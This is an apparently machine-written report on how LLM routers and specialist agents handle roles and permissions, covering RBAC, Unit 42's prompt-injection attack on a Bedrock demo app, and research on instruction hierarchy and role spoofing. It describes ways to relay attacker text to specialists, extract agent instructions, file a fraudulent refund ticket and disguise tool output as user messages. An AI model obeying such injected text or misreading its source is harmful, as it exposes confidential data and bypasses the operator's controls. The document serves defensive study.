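# Role impersonation and access-control bypass in LLM routers that dispatch to specialist agents

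## How a router with specialist agents works, and what "role" means in it

A large language model is a program that reads text and writes text in reply. Companies use these models to give employees access to internal services through one chat window. An employee types a request, and a first model, called the router, picks one of several specialist assistants, such as one for human resources, finance or IT. That assistant then looks up a record or files a form. Because the router works on ordinary language, the employee can also write about who should answer or who is asking. For example, the employee might tell the assistant to "act as" the payroll specialist, or claim to be a payroll clerk. Security people call this role impersonation when the employee isn't entitled to the role. It becomes an access-control bypass if the system then reads or changes something that the employee had no permission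 to read or change.

Whether a request gets that far depends on parts of the system the employee never sees. It also depends on the meaning of "role", which has several meanings within that system.

### Prompts, tools and agents

A model's input starts with a system prompt, in which the operator (the company that runs the assistant) gives standing instructions about the job, tone and limits. The user's messages and the model's earlier replies come after it. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Context Management*, the model has access only to this conversation history. It has no other information about who is typing.

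A model acts through tool calls. The developer gives the model a list of functions, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. To call one, the model writes the name and arguments in a fixed format. Ordinary code then runs the function and adds the result to the conversation, so the model never accesses a database directly.

This division of labour lets the code hold facts that the model cannot see or alter. OpenAI's *Agent definitions* gives the example of a tool that looks up the current user's age and takes no arguments. The program that starts the run passes in a record, called the run context, with the user's name and ID number, and the tool's code reads the name from there. The model can call the tool but cannot give it another person's name. OpenAI recommends the run context for information about the logged-in user.

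An agent consists of a model, its instructions and its tools. The software developer Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Agents SDK*, describes the agent in OpenAI's toolkit as little more than a system prompt plus access to particular tools. An "HR agent" and a "finance agent" may run on the same model and differ only in the instructions and the list of functions that the program loads with it.

### The router and its specialists

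A specialist agent has instructions, tools and often credentials for one area of work. The router reads each request and decides which specialist handles it. It then passes the request to that specialist, along with anything it adds about the person asking, in a step called the handoff.

In OpenAI's toolkit, the router chooses a specialist by making a tool call. In an example from OpenAI's *Handoffs*, a specialist named Refund Agent appears to the router's model as a function named transfer_to_refund_agent. The model reads the conversation and writes the function's name, and the code then switches to the refund agent, which answers the user directly using its own instructions and tools. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* also describes a second pattern, in which a manager agent calls specialists as helpers and writes the final reply itself. A router that also splits up tasks and merges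 answers in this way is called a supervisor.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) released a managed version in December 2024, and AWS's *Introducing multi-agent collaboration capability for Amazon Bedrock (preview)* describes two modes. In the first, a supervisor analyses every request, breaks it down and calls the specialists in sequence or in parallel. In the second, a lighter routing step sends simple requests straight to one specialist and falls back on the full supervisor when a request is complex or its intent is unclear. The developer describes each specialist to the supervisor in a sentence or two of plain English, for instance saying that it can call a certain agent for social media analytics. Routing therefore depends on comparing the developer's descriptions with text the user writes.

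AWS closed the managed product to new customers on 30 July 2026, though existing agents still run, and now points developers to a successor called AgentCore. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode* says that the routing mode "is not straightforward today" in AgentCore, where developers can offer specialists to a supervisor as tools or write the collaboration in their own code. Developers are therefore responsible for more of the connections between agents, and so for more of the security.

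OpenAI advises developers to start with one agent and add others only for a reason, such as when a specialist needs different tools or a different approval policy. Specialists added for these reasons have different access, so sending a request to one rather than another changes what the system can do next.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Workload–Router–Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization*, use "LLM router" in a different sense, for a component that chooses a model, a hardware pool and a configuration for each request to balance cost, accuracy, speed and energy. Such a router sends an easy question to a cheap model and a hard one to a strong model. Their software also screens requests for unsafe content, but the screening assesses the text, not the sender's permissions. From here on, "router" means the component that chooses among specialists.

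### One request from login to answer

Ana works in sales at a company whose assistant has three specialist agents, for HR, finance and IT. She asks it for last month's payslip. An AWS reference design for customer support has the same structure, and its steps apply here with little change.

1. Ana logs in. The login service checks that she is who she says she is and issues a token, a short data record that her browser will send with every request.
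2. The browser sends her message and the token to the runtime, the program that hosts the agents. The runtime checks the token against the login service and extracts her identity from it. No model has run yet.
3. The runtime forwards the message to the supervisor, along with the user information and a memory of earlier conversations.
4. The supervisor's model reads the message, works out what it is about and picks a specialist. For a payslip that is HR.
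5. The HR specialist's model reads the request and writes a tool call for the payslip function. In the AWS design such calls pass through a gateway to small programs that query the company's systems.
6. The result comes back, the specialist's model words a reply, and the supervisor returns it to Ana, merging it with other answers if more than one specialist took part.

Models do the work in the last three steps. Everything before them is ordinary code, which gives the same result however persuasively Ana writes. The tool call in step 5 needs particular care, because the payslip system must be given both whose payslip to fetch and who is asking for it. In this AWS design, the supervisor passes authenticated requests to the specialists, so they receive Ana's identity with her question. The same guidance also outlines a variant on the older managed product, with a login and a check at the entrance,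 followed by specialists that write and run their own database queries. It doesn't mention the user's identity after the entrance check. An overview may simply omit that detail, but a developer who builds from it still has to pass the identity on to the specialists and their queries.

### Authentication, authorisation and role-based access control

Steps 1 and 2 are authentication, which establishes who someone is. Under the definition in the *Glossary* of the digital identity guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency, a person authenticates by proving possession and control of something bound to an account, such as a password or a security key. Authorisation is the separate decision to grant access to something. Even when a system is certain that a user is Ana, it must still decide whether she may see a given record.

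Most large organisations make that second decision through role-based access control (RBAC). David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn formalised it in 1992, and it became an American national standard in 2004, with a revision in 2012 (NIST, *Role Based Access Control RBAC*). An administrator assigns permissions to roles, and users acquire those permissions by being members of the roles (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001, *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*). When somebody moves to another department, the administrator changes their role and their permissions change with it.

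The classic formal statement comes from Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*. Their base model has four sets: users U, roles R, permissions P and sessions S. A role is a job function or job title, and a permission is approval for a particular kind of access to particular objects. Two relations join the sets. UA lists pairs of users and roles, so it records who holds which job. PA lists pairs of permissions and roles, so it records what each job allows. A session s is one stretch of use, such as the time between logging in and logging out. It belongs to a single user, user(s), for as long as it lasts, and it has a set of active roles that must satisfy

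roles(s) ⊆ { r : (user(s), r) ∈ UA }.

The permissions available in the session are then the union, over every active role r, of

{ p : (p, r) ∈ PA }.

Nothing in these two lines depends on what the user says about herself. The result follows from the session's owner and from two lists that, in the model, only a security officer can edit. Ana can switch on any role she already holds, but she cannot add a pair to UA by announcing it. (How sessions behave when one identity legitimately acts for another is a matter for conventional systems, which have their own rules for it.)

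The assistant at Ana's company offers 20 permissions across the three specialists: six in HR, eight in finance and six in IT. Her role gives her five of them.

| Specialist | Ana may | Ana may not |
|---|---|---|
| HR (6) | read her own payslip; request leave | read anyone's payslip; approve leave; edit staff records; change the bank account that receives a salary |
| Finance (8) | file an expense claim; read her own claims | read all claims; approve claims; pay invoices; add suppliers; read the ledger; export the accounts |
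| IT (6) | open a ticket | read all tickets; close tickets; reset other people's passwords; grant access to applications; disable accounts |

Ana has legitimate reasons to use all three specialists. Blocking her from the finance specialist, for example, would stop her from claiming her train fare. Some permissions differ only in scope. Reading her own payslip and reading anyone's payslip may well be the same function called with a different employee number. RBAC can express this difference, since Sandhu and colleagues allow a permission to be as narrow as one file or as broad as a whole department's files. The system still has to enforce the difference each time the function runs.

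### Roles that are not jobs, and claims that are not proofs

In RBAC, a role is a job function with permissions attached, such as payroll clerk, sales representative or auditor. This report calls it an organisational role. In a language model's input, a role is a label on a piece of text. "System" marks the operator's instructions, "user" marks what the person typed, "assistant" marks the model's own replies and "tool" marks the results of tool calls. These are message roles, and they affect how much weight the model should give the text. OpenAI notes that information in the system or developer message ranks higher in the chain of command than the same information in the user's input. Messages from Ana, the payroll clerk and the chief executive are all labelled "user", so a message role doesn't show what job the sender has.

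Cloud documentation uses "role" in further senses. In AWS's *Use multi-agent collaboration with Amazon Bedrock Agents*, the supervisor relies on written instructions to understand each collaborator's "role", meaning its speciality. An AWS "service role" is a set of permissions that a program takes on when it runs. So "the HR agent has the HR role" could describe a label in a prompt, a speciality or a real grant of access, and people discussing a design may not notice that they mean different things.

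An asserted claim is a statement of identity or permission that someone makes in text without proof, such as when a user writes in a chat that she works in payroll. NIST has a near equivalent in "claimed identity", a person's declaration of unvalidated and unverified attributes. A verified claim is an identity or permission attribute that a login system issues and that code checks.

Systems usually carry verified claims in a JSON Web Token, the kind of token Ana's browser sends in step 2. *JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones, Bradley and Sakimura, 2015) defines a claim as a piece of information about a subject, stored as a name and a value. Standard claims cover who issued the token, whom it describes and when it expires. The paper's worked example includes a claim called is_root with the value "true", root being the administrator account with full control on many computers. Anyone could type the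 same claim into a chat window, but in the token it comes with a cryptographic code that the issuer computes with a secret key. A recipient with the key can recompute the code and reject the token if anybody has changed a character. The standard also permits unsecured tokens without a signature, so a claim is evidence only once the recipient has checked the code.

NIST uses "assertion" to mean the login system's own statement to an application about a user who has authenticated. An assertion in that sense is verified, unlike an asserted claim in the sense used above.

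### Persona, configuration and credential

When Ana talks to "the HR agent", three different things give that agent its identity.

A specialist agent's "role" can mean three things. The first is its persona, the identity the model speaks as, which consists of wording such as a name, a tone, and sentences that begin "As your HR assistant". The second is its configuration, the instructions and tools that the program has loaded for this part of the conversation. The third is its credential, the proof of authority sent with its tool calls, which the payslip system or the ledger uses to decide whether to answer.

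Developers choose whose authority the credential represents, and one option is the agent's own. The sample policies in AWS's *Create a service role for Amazon Bedrock Agents* allow an agent to run models, query knowledge bases and call other agents. Their conditions restrict access by AWS account and by agent, and none refers to the person in the chat. Sandhu and colleagues noted in 1996 that a "user" in RBAC could be an intelligent autonomous agent, but they limited the term to human beings for simplicity. An agent with its own service account is a user in that broader sense, and its roles may grant far more access than Ana's.

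The other option is to have the agent act under the authority of the person who asked. AWS supports both in AgentCore, and *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2025) describes agents that act "on behalf of users or by themselves". In a chain of agents, the choice comes up again at every link. Dantuluri and Sundi, who work for a company that sells security software for agents, describe in *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) a primary agent that delegates to sub-agents, each of which may hold its own credentials. They say the chain of authority ideally starts from a human grant, which suggests that in practice it may not.

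A typed message affects these layers differently. It can change the persona directly: if Ana tells the HR specialist to speak as the chief financial officer, its replies may start to sound like one, but the specialist keeps the same six HR permissions and the same credential. The configuration changes when the router hands over to another specialist. Because the router chooses by reading text, a message can also cause this change, but only among the specialists that the developer has connected. A message cannot rewrite a credential. But if each specialist has its own, the credential changes with every handoff, and Ana's wording has helped to select the new one. If the credential derives from Ana's login instead, it stays hers whichever specialist answers and whatever that specialist calls itself.

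## How an "act as" prompt moves the router

Ana's wording can change which specialist answers her. The effect of an "act as" request depends on how the router chooses a specialist and what else the router can do, both of which vary by product.

### How routers choose

In some routers, the model only picks a label for the request from a fixed list, and ordinary code sends the request to the specialist with that label. AWS's *Workflow for routing* lists "front doors to enterprise functions" among the uses of this pattern, and Ana's assistant is one of these front doors.

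AWS publishes a version of the classifier prompt for Bedrock Agents, its older managed product, in *Advanced prompt templates*. The prompt consists of the developer's list of specialists, the conversation so far and the user's latest request, followed by an instruction to return only one specialist. The model can instead return "undecidable" if the request needs several specialists, is unclear or too complex, or concerns none of them, and the full supervisor then takes over. The template has no place for the caller's job or permissions, so the classifier cannot judge whether the caller is allowed to make the request.

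In other products, the router is a full model that can talk to the user and use tools to transfer the conversation. OpenAI's toolkit gives it one function for each specialist, as in the earlier refund example. *Multi-Agent Systems in ADK*, part of the documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit, describes a single function, transfer_to_agent, that takes the specialist's name as its argument. When the model writes this call, the surrounding code intercepts it, looks up the name among the application's agents and switches execution to that agent.

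In Microsoft's toolkit, the developer can replace a specialist's general description with a separate transfer reason for each connection between two agents. In *A Tour of Handoff Orchestration Pattern* (2026), a returns agent may transfer a case to a fraud agent for "Suspected return fraud or abuse", and the model receives that phrase as the description of the transfer function. A user who guesses the phrase can write a message to fit it.

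A supervisor stays in the conversation and sends messages to specialists. In Bedrock, it uses a function called AgentCommunication__sendMessage both to do this and to answer the user, whom AWS's supervisor template counts among the agents ("other agents, including the User"). In LangChain's *Subagents*, a guide to a popular open-source toolkit, the supervisor calls each specialist as a tool and writes the request as the tool's argument. LangChain uses "router" more narrowly, for a step that typically classifies a request once, with no memory of the conversation. Bedrock's classifier does receive the earlier conversation, so a remark Ana made several messages ago can still affect where her next request goes.

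In all these designs, code limits where the router can send a request. An agent in Microsoft's toolkit can transfer only along connections the developer has declared, but if the developer declares none, the Python version connects every agent to every other. Google lets the developer set whether an agent may transfer to agents above, below or alongside it. These limits are normally the same for every user.

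OpenAI also lets the developer attach a function that decides at runtime whether a transfer is available. The function is ordinary code, so it can check the logged-in user's record. A company could use it to remove the finance transfer for a contractor who has no business with finance. It would do little about Ana, who needs the transfer to file her own claims, because the same transfer gives access for both filing and approving claims.

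### What changes at the handoff

A system can load a specialist's instructions and tools without using a second agent. In one design that LangChain documents, a single agent has a variable such as active_agent, and the "finance agent" is one possible value of that variable. A tool call changes the variable, and code reads it before every model call to choose the system prompt and tools.

The products differ more in how much of the conversation they pass on.

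| Design | What the specialist's model sees of the conversation |
|---|---|
| Bedrock Agents, supervisor | The supervisor's message; the history too, if the developer turns on sharing |
| OpenAI, handoff | The entire history, unless the developer filters it |
| Google ADK, transfer | The shared session, including values that other agents have saved there |
| LangChain, specialist as a tool | The supervisor's request, labelled as a user message; more if the developer adds it |
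| LangChain, handoff | The running history within one agent; the developer's selection between separate agents |
| Microsoft, handoff | One transcript that all the agents share |

In the walkthrough that AWS published with the Bedrock feature, the developer creates a separate new service role for each specialist and for the supervisor, so switching specialists also switches credentials. In the other toolkits, a handoff changes the prompt, the tools and the context, and each tool's code uses whatever credential the developer gave it.

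AWS advises developers to share the conversation history with a specialist when they need continuity, and not to share it when a long history might confuse a simple specialist. A setting in AWS's *CollaboratorConfiguration* turns this sharing on or off. LangChain also warns that sharing the history can cause confusion and raise costs.

Passing the full history to the next specialist can also expose confidential information. Suppose the HR specialist has fetched Ana's staff record, which contains a manager's private note, and its instructions forbid it to show her the note. If the conversation then moves to the finance specialist with its full history, the finance specialist receives the note but has no instruction to withhold it. OpenAI supplies a filter that removes all tool calls from the history, but the developer has to add it.

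Google's toolkit also lets an agent save its final reply under a name in the shared session. If a developer puts that name in another agent's instructions, the toolkit fills in the saved text when the second agent runs. Google's example uses a harmless value, the name of a capital city. But if the first agent's reply repeated something Ana had typed, her words would appear in the second agent's instructions, which normally carry more weight than a user message.

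### Three results of one request

Suppose Ana tells the assistant to act as the finance agent and list everyone's expense claims. Her role lets her read only her own. The router can respond in three ways, and the reply she sees may look much the same in each case.

The router may answer in the voice of a finance specialist without transferring the conversation, so that only its persona changes. This can happen in a branch Microsoft describes, where the first agent replies directly instead of calling a transfer function and the workflow pauses for the user's next message. A router with no function for reading claims can only invent a list of them, and Ana, or a colleague who sees her screenshot, might mistake the list for a real breach. A pure classifier cannot produce this result because its output is meant to be a label.

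Imitation can still leak whatever the router's model has in its input, such as the operator's instructions, the descriptions of the specialists and the conversation history. A supervisor may have access to more, like the one in the AWS walkthrough, which can search its own knowledge base of documents. If a developer puts a database password or the limit for automatic claim approval in the router's prompt, anyone who can open the chat window might be able to extract it without involving a specialist.

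The router may instead transfer Ana to the real finance specialist, treating "act as the finance agent" as a statement of topic, like "I have a finance question". The model now runs with the finance instructions and the eight finance functions, including the one that reads all claims. If the specialist has its own service role, the credential has changed too. Ana has gained nothing improper so far. Whether she sees her colleagues' claims depends on whether the specialist's model calls that function and whose credential it uses. Even if the finance system rejects every call, the specialist may reveal its instructions and its list of functions. If the design passes on the conversation history, the specialist may also reveal results that another specialist fetched earlier.

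With a supervisor, Ana's request can also reach the finance specialist as text the supervisor wrote. The LangChain code labels that text "user", the same label Ana's message would have had if she had typed to the specialist directly. The configuration changes, as in a transfer, and the credential may change with it. The request's apparent author also changes, which is separate from the specialist's persona, configuration and credential. Even without this change of author, models are poor at judging where text came from.

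A supervisor that rewords a request can make impersonation harder to detect. AWS notes that a supervisor may paraphrase the user's request, and the Bedrock template instructs it to give specialists "full context and details" because they don't have the whole conversation. If Ana wrote that she was the finance director and needed the claims for an audit, the supervisor might tell the specialist that the finance director needs the claims for an audit. Nothing in that message shows the specialist that the job title was only Ana's own statement.

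The relay also affects which results reach the user. LangChain advises developers to have each specialist put its results in its final message, since the supervisor receives nothing else. A developer may therefore write a specialist that returns complete data, expecting the supervisor to pick out the relevant part. If the supervisor forwards everything, Ana receives data that the developer didn't intend users to see.

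Logs can distinguish the three cases. Bedrock's trace lists each specialist that ran, and Microsoft's Python toolkit records the source and target of every handoff. If a reply sounds like the finance specialist but the log contains neither a transfer nor a message to that specialist, the router was imitating it.

### Unit 42's attack on a Bedrock application

Jay Chen and Royce Lu of the security company Palo Alto Networks tried both the transfer and the relay on a running application. Unit 42, the company's threat research group, published their account, *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, in April 2026.

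The researchers used the Energy-Efficiency Management System, a sample application from an AWS workshop. Its supervisor manages one specialist that forecasts energy consumption, one that advises on solar panels and one that works on reducing peak load. All the agents ran on Amazon's Nova Premier model with the default prompts. The attacker was an ordinary user with access to the chat window. The researchers left off two protections, Bedrock's guardrails, which filter what goes into and comes out of the agents, and the pre-processing step, in which a model checks a request before the agents start work on it.

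The attack had four stages.

1. The attacker finds out whether the application uses the routing classifier or only the supervisor. The two have different prompt templates, so a message that refers to features of those templates gets a different reply from each.
2. The attacker finds out which specialists exist. A request that fits no single specialist goes to the supervisor in either mode, because the classifier escalates it. The template forbids the supervisor to disclose its agents and tools, so the researchers asked for a general description of what the agents could do. The answer did not give exact names, but it was enough to work out each specialist's purpose.
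3. The attacker gets a text of their choosing to one specialist. In supervisor mode, the researchers' message asked the supervisor to pass the text on without rewording it. In routing mode, the message referred to the specialist's subject so clearly that the classifier sent it there.
4. The specialist acts on the text.

Unit 42 demonstrated the last stage three times. The solar panel specialist, reached through the supervisor, paraphrased its role, capabilities and operating rules but did not reveal its exact system prompt. The peak load specialist, reached through the classifier, described the purpose, required inputs and expected outputs of its tools. A paraphrase might leave out a password, but it reveals a business rule as clearly as the original wording does. A description of a tool's inputs also shows an attacker what to supply in the next attack.

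In the third demonstration, the solar panel specialist opened a fraudulent support ticket. It was supposed to open tickets only for solar panel problems it could not resolve automatically. The attacker supplied the contents: customer number 1, an urgent hardware failure, and a request for a refund of 20,000 and 1,000 free credits. The tool log shows that the call included the attacker's text. Unit 42 describes the ticket as issuing the refund, but the log shows only that the specialist created a ticket requesting it.

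The researchers attribute these results to a general weakness of language models, which cannot reliably tell a developer's instructions from a hostile user's text, and say they found no flaw in Bedrock. When they turned on Bedrock's guardrail against prompt attacks, it stopped every attack they had demonstrated. Amazon's security team worked with them and confirmed that the guardrails and the pre-processing step block these attacks when developers configure them properly.

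### How much one demo application can establish

The study shows that an ordinary chat user can choose which specialist receives a message and can have a supervisor deliver it unchanged. The supervisor normally paraphrases messages, but this offers little protection if the user can ask it not to. It is much less certain how often this would work elsewhere, because Unit 42 tested one application on one model and reported worked examples without success rates or a comparison between models. Palo Alto Networks also sells a product that protects AI applications from such attacks, although Amazon's involvement makes it unlikely that the basic findings are wrong.

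The unprotected settings were plausible. According to AWS, pre-processing is off by default for every supported model, and guardrails are optional in the Bedrock walkthrough. Companies that move to AgentCore keep their guardrails, but AWS says AgentCore does not directly reproduce customised pre-processing prompts. A company that relied on one has to rebuild that defence itself.

The researchers report that the guardrail stopped the attacks they had already written, but this test doesn't show how well it would stop attacks rewritten to get past it. A filter against prompt attacks also judges the text of a request, and Ana's plain request for everyone's expense claims may contain nothing that looks like an attack. The filter has no list of who may read which claims.

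Unit 42 also describes no check of the user's organisational role. Its stated assumptions cover the attacker's access to the chat window, the model, the prompts and the two protections. The attacker overcame two limits, a prompt instruction against disclosing agents and tools and the intended use of the ticket tool. The study describes no permission check behind either limit, so the researchers bypassed instructions rather than an RBAC check.

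The customer number comes closest to raising an access-control question. The model filled it in from the attacker's message when calling the ticket tool, which it could not have done if the tool had taken the number from the login record. The researchers say the refund was for the attacker, so the number may have been the attacker's own, and they report no attempt to use someone else's. A test of access control would need a second customer's number and a ticket system that checks which customer is logged in. That check would happen after the specialist had called the tool, a point none of the four stages reached.

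## Why a model confuses who is speaking

The confusion between users' and developers' text that Unit 42 exploited begins with the form in which a model receives a conversation.

### One stream of tokens

A chat window shows separate messages from separate senders, but the model receives one unbroken sequence of tokens, short pieces of text such as words or parts of words. A set of formatting rules called a chat template joins the operator's instructions, Ana's messages, the model's earlier replies and tool results end to end, with markers where each message starts and stops. A word just after the opening marker gives the message's role, such as "user" or "tool".

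The markers are special tokens, which only the template can insert. If Ana types the characters that spell a marker, the software breaks them into ordinary tokens, which differ from the genuine marker. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, the application sets the role and the model cannot change it. A model could therefore always identify a message's sender by finding the latest genuine marker and reading the role beside it. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) proves that a network with only two layers can follow this rule, and commercial models have many more.

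Even a correct role label can be vague. OpenAI defines the user role as input from end users or a catch-all for data that the model needs, so it can cover both text that Ana typed and a document that a program pasted in.

### The instruction hierarchy

Message roles matter because AI companies train models to rank instructions by them. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the order, from most to least trusted, as system, developer, user, tool. The system level belongs to OpenAI, and the developer level to the company that builds the assistant. Suppose the company has told the HR specialist never to reveal managers' private notes. If Ana asks for the note about her, the model should refuse, because the developer outranks the user. If her staff record contains an instruction to email the file somewhere, the model should ignore it, because text from a tool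 has no authority of its own.

Applying the ranking takes judgement because a message isn't always clearly an instruction or data. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives each message m a privilege level ℓ(m) and divides its meaning, in a given context, into an instruction part and a data part. An email that is only information in one conversation can, in another, amount to a request to share project details that the system prompt restricts to the organisation.

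Models learn the ranking of roles through training. OpenAI introduced a three-level version on GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2024, according to the news site The Decoder, and added the developer level in its 2026 training data. Each example in that data contains an instruction from a higher role and an attempt by a lower role to break it, and a short program checks whether the reply obeyed the higher one. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) explain in *IH-Challenge* why such training is hard: a model may fail because the instruction itself was difficult, conflicts can be nuanced, and models can learn shortcuts such as refusing harmless requests. The training raised an experimental version of GPT-5 Mini from 0.83 to 0.95 on conflicts between developer and user, but left it at 0.86 on conflicts between system and developer. Even a score of 0.95 means failing one test in twenty, which would be unacceptable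 for a permission check.

Many models follow the ranking far less consistently. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, set system instructions against user instructions in eight models. Some favoured the system message, some favoured the user message, and in others the choice of channel made no difference.

*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) looked for the cause by keeping the wording of conflicting instructions fixed and changing only their position and role. It tested 14 open-weight models in 26 configurations, running most of the models with extended reasoning both on and off. When two conflicting lines stood in the same message, the first won 72 to 95% of the time, depending on the configuration. In every Qwen model, an operator's policy at the start of the system message lost most of its conflicts with a later line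 from the user, a tool or a saved note. OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly followed the policy when they acted at all.

In conflicts over which tool to call or where to write a file, models followed the policy less often when it was a real system message than when it was user text under an "operator policy" heading. This was true in every one of the 26 configurations, by 6 to 49 percentage points. The conflicts were harmless, so these results don't measure how often a model would break a security rule, but they do show that the system role does not reliably protect a policy. By a keyword count, at most 3% of replies mentioned the conflict, so an operator would rarely learn from a reply that the model had dropped a policy.

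### Shortcuts in role learning

Training against attacks can improve a model's scores without teaching it to use the role labels. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (*The Illusion of Role Separation*, 2025) tested this with chatbots whose system prompts told them to refuse certain requests. They added an instruction to ignore those limits, either in the user's message or in the system prompt. A model that uses role labels should respond differently in the two cases. A version of GPT-3.5 with hierarchy training refused 99.8% of requests when the override came from the user and 99.2% when it came from the system prompt. The ordinary version refused 100% and 74% respectively, so it was more sensitive to the source. The training appears to have taught the model to react to suspicious wording wherever it appeared.

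The team then trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 harmless examples to see which cues it would use to identify roles. One cue was the type of task. The model obeyed a user's request to check the grammar of a sentence, although the system prompt had given it a different job, because grammar checks resembled the system tasks in its training data. When the team swapped the system and user texts, the model's output hardly changed.

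Adding swapped examples to the training reduced this problem but showed that the model also relied on how close text was to the start of the input. In one test, the model resisted every attack until the researchers put a few general sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", before the main instruction. It then resisted fewer than half. Changing only the position numbers that the network attaches to tokens also weakened the instruction's effect.

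To fix this, they left a large gap in the position numbers between system and user text, which gives the network a clearer signal of where one role ends. In the first round of training, this raised Llama's resistance to system prompt extraction from 33% to 62%, but its resistance to one set of hijacking attacks rose only from 33% to 37%. The experiment had just two roles, and the model was supposed to treat everything from the user as data. Ana's assistant has a harder task because it must carry out her legitimate instructions and refuse the others.

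### Role probes

All these experiments looked at what models wrote, whereas *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured their activations, the lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer. A role probe is a simple classifier that uses a token's activations to estimate which role the model has assigned to it.

To build the probes, the team took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in five different labels: system, user, the model's own reasoning, assistant and tool. Since the words were the same every time, a probe could learn only what the label did to the activations. For a token t with activations h_t, the team defines

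Userness(t) = P(user | h_t),

the probability that the probe gives to the user role. The other roles have matching scores.

The probes then showed that a text's style mattered more than its label. In a conversation about gardening on gpt-oss-20b, the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct labels, 83% with no labels and 85% with the whole conversation marked as a user's message. When the team repeated the test on four models with 200 conversations, text by real users that was relabelled as tool output still scored 76 to 88% as user text and never more than 20% as tool text.

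Position mattered most for the system role. On gpt-oss-20b, unlabelled text at the very start of the input scored close to 100% as system text, while a genuine system message inserted 100 tokens later scored about 5%. This fits the position shortcut that Wang and colleagues found by a different method.

The team next tested whether this confusion makes attacks work. They asked an agent with command-line access to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of passwords. They placed the same command in 212 different frames. Some frames stated that the text came from the user, some copied other models' templates and some gave no hint of a role. Over 1,000 attempts, success rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest. Frames that declared the text to be the user's made up 24% of the total and all of the top 5% by Userness.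 Userness still predicted success after the team accounted for the role each frame declared. The same paper also describes how text that imitates a model's own reasoning can lead it to comply with requests it would normally refuse.

The rise from 2% to 70% comes from gpt-oss-20b alone. In a smaller test by the same team, plain hidden commands succeeded 26% of the time against that model and at most 2% of the time against five others, so the 70% figure is probably too high for stronger models. Misperceived roles also may not explain every failure. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that when system and user instructions conflicted, Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, but its activations predicted which instruction it would follow. By adjusting those activations, they raised the share of replies that obeyed the system instruction from 13% to 53%. They tried this on only four conflicts,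 but the result suggests that some failures come from how a model weighs two instructions rather than how it identifies their senders.

### Tool output that poses as the user

Edelman and colleagues tested newer commercial models with a stronger attack they call role spoofing. The attacker controls part of a tool's result, such as an email or a web page, and inserts text that imitates both the wording of a user's request and the markers around a user's message.

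The researchers wanted to test whether a model mistakes inserted text for the user's, separately from whether it will do something harmful. In their own test environment, they therefore drew the user's task and the attacker's task from the same pool of everyday jobs, such as forwarding an email or changing a thermostat. AgentDojo, an existing set of prompt injection tests, includes some attacker tasks that a model might refuse from anybody, so there they compared how often the model did each task when the request came from the real user and when it came from the inserted text.

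| Model | Own tests: injected task done | AgentDojo: user asks | AgentDojo: injected | Injected as share of user's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 28.6% | 29.7% | 103.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98.5% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
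| Gemini 3 Pro | not reported | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.5% | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96.3% |

In their own tests, the injected task succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did no better than most other models in AgentDojo. The figure above 100% for Claude Opus 5 is within the margin of error.

The attacker in these tests had more freedom than many real attackers, because the inserted text reached the model with every character intact. Many tools add a backslash before quotation marks or otherwise alter special characters. The attacker could not, however, use genuine special tokens. With AgentDojo's standard output format, the attack failed on Claude Opus 5 but reached 87% of the user's rate on GPT-5.4. With JSON, another common format, it reached 83% on GPT-5.4 and 84% on Claude Opus 5. Changing the format of a tool's output therefore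 reduced the problem but did not remove it.

### Training against one cue

The same team offers an explanation for why models keep making this mistake. A network can identify the sender from the wording, from anything that looks like a marker, or only from genuine markers. Their two-layer network can follow any of these rules, and each gives different results under attack.

| Source of the decision | Ordinary conversation | Imitated wording | Imitated markers | Both imitated |
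|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Any marker, real or imitated | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Real markers only | right | right | right | right |

Every rule for identifying the speaker works on ordinary conversations, so training on them does not favour the safe rule. To see which rule training produces, the team trained small networks on artificial conversations in which user and tool messages contained words from different distributions. After the stage that corresponds to instruction training, the networks relied on wording to identify the speaker. The team then trained them on tool messages with user-like wording and user messages with tool-like wording. The networks learned to identify the speaker correctly in these cases, but they began to accept imitated markers, which they had previously resisted.

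A test on a full-size model gave similar results. Before extra training, Qwen3.5-27B misidentified the sender in every spoofed example. After training against imitated wording, it was right on all new examples of that kind but still wrong on every imitation of Qwen's own markers. Training against imitated markers had the reverse effect. The paper accepts that developers may eliminate this attack by training on it, but doubts that adding such cases would teach a model the safe rule.

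### Probes as a detector

The proposed defence relies on the application always having a record of each message's true role. If a probe indicates that the model is representing part of a tool's result as something other than tool output, the application can flag that part.

The team first tried asking the model who had sent a passage. This worked until the attacker's text included an instruction about how to answer, after which Gemma 4 31B missed nearly every attack and Qwen3.5-27B caught only 25%. Probes on the models' activations still caught these attacks, even though the team had trained the probes on invented conversations that were filled with random tokens and contained no attacks. On test data for both models, the probes caught more than 99% of the attacks that had worked at least once in eight tries, with no false alarms.

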